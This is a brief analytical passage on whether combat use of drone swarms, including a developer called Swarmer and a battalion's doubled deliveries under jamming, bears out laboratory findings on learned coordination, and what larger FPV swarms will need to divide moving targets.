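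Combat use so far neither confirms nor refutes the laboratory results on learned coordination. Swarmer's mission total and the battalion's doubled deliveries aren't comparisons of the same group with and without jamming, and the public descriptions don't establish that either group uses a learned coordination policy. The simulations are more relevant to the systems developers want to build next. By spring 2026, Swarmer had spent six to seven months preparing its system for groups of ten or more FPV drones. If those drones have to divide moving targets among themselves, they will need to exchange more messages than a team of three, or cooperate without messages.
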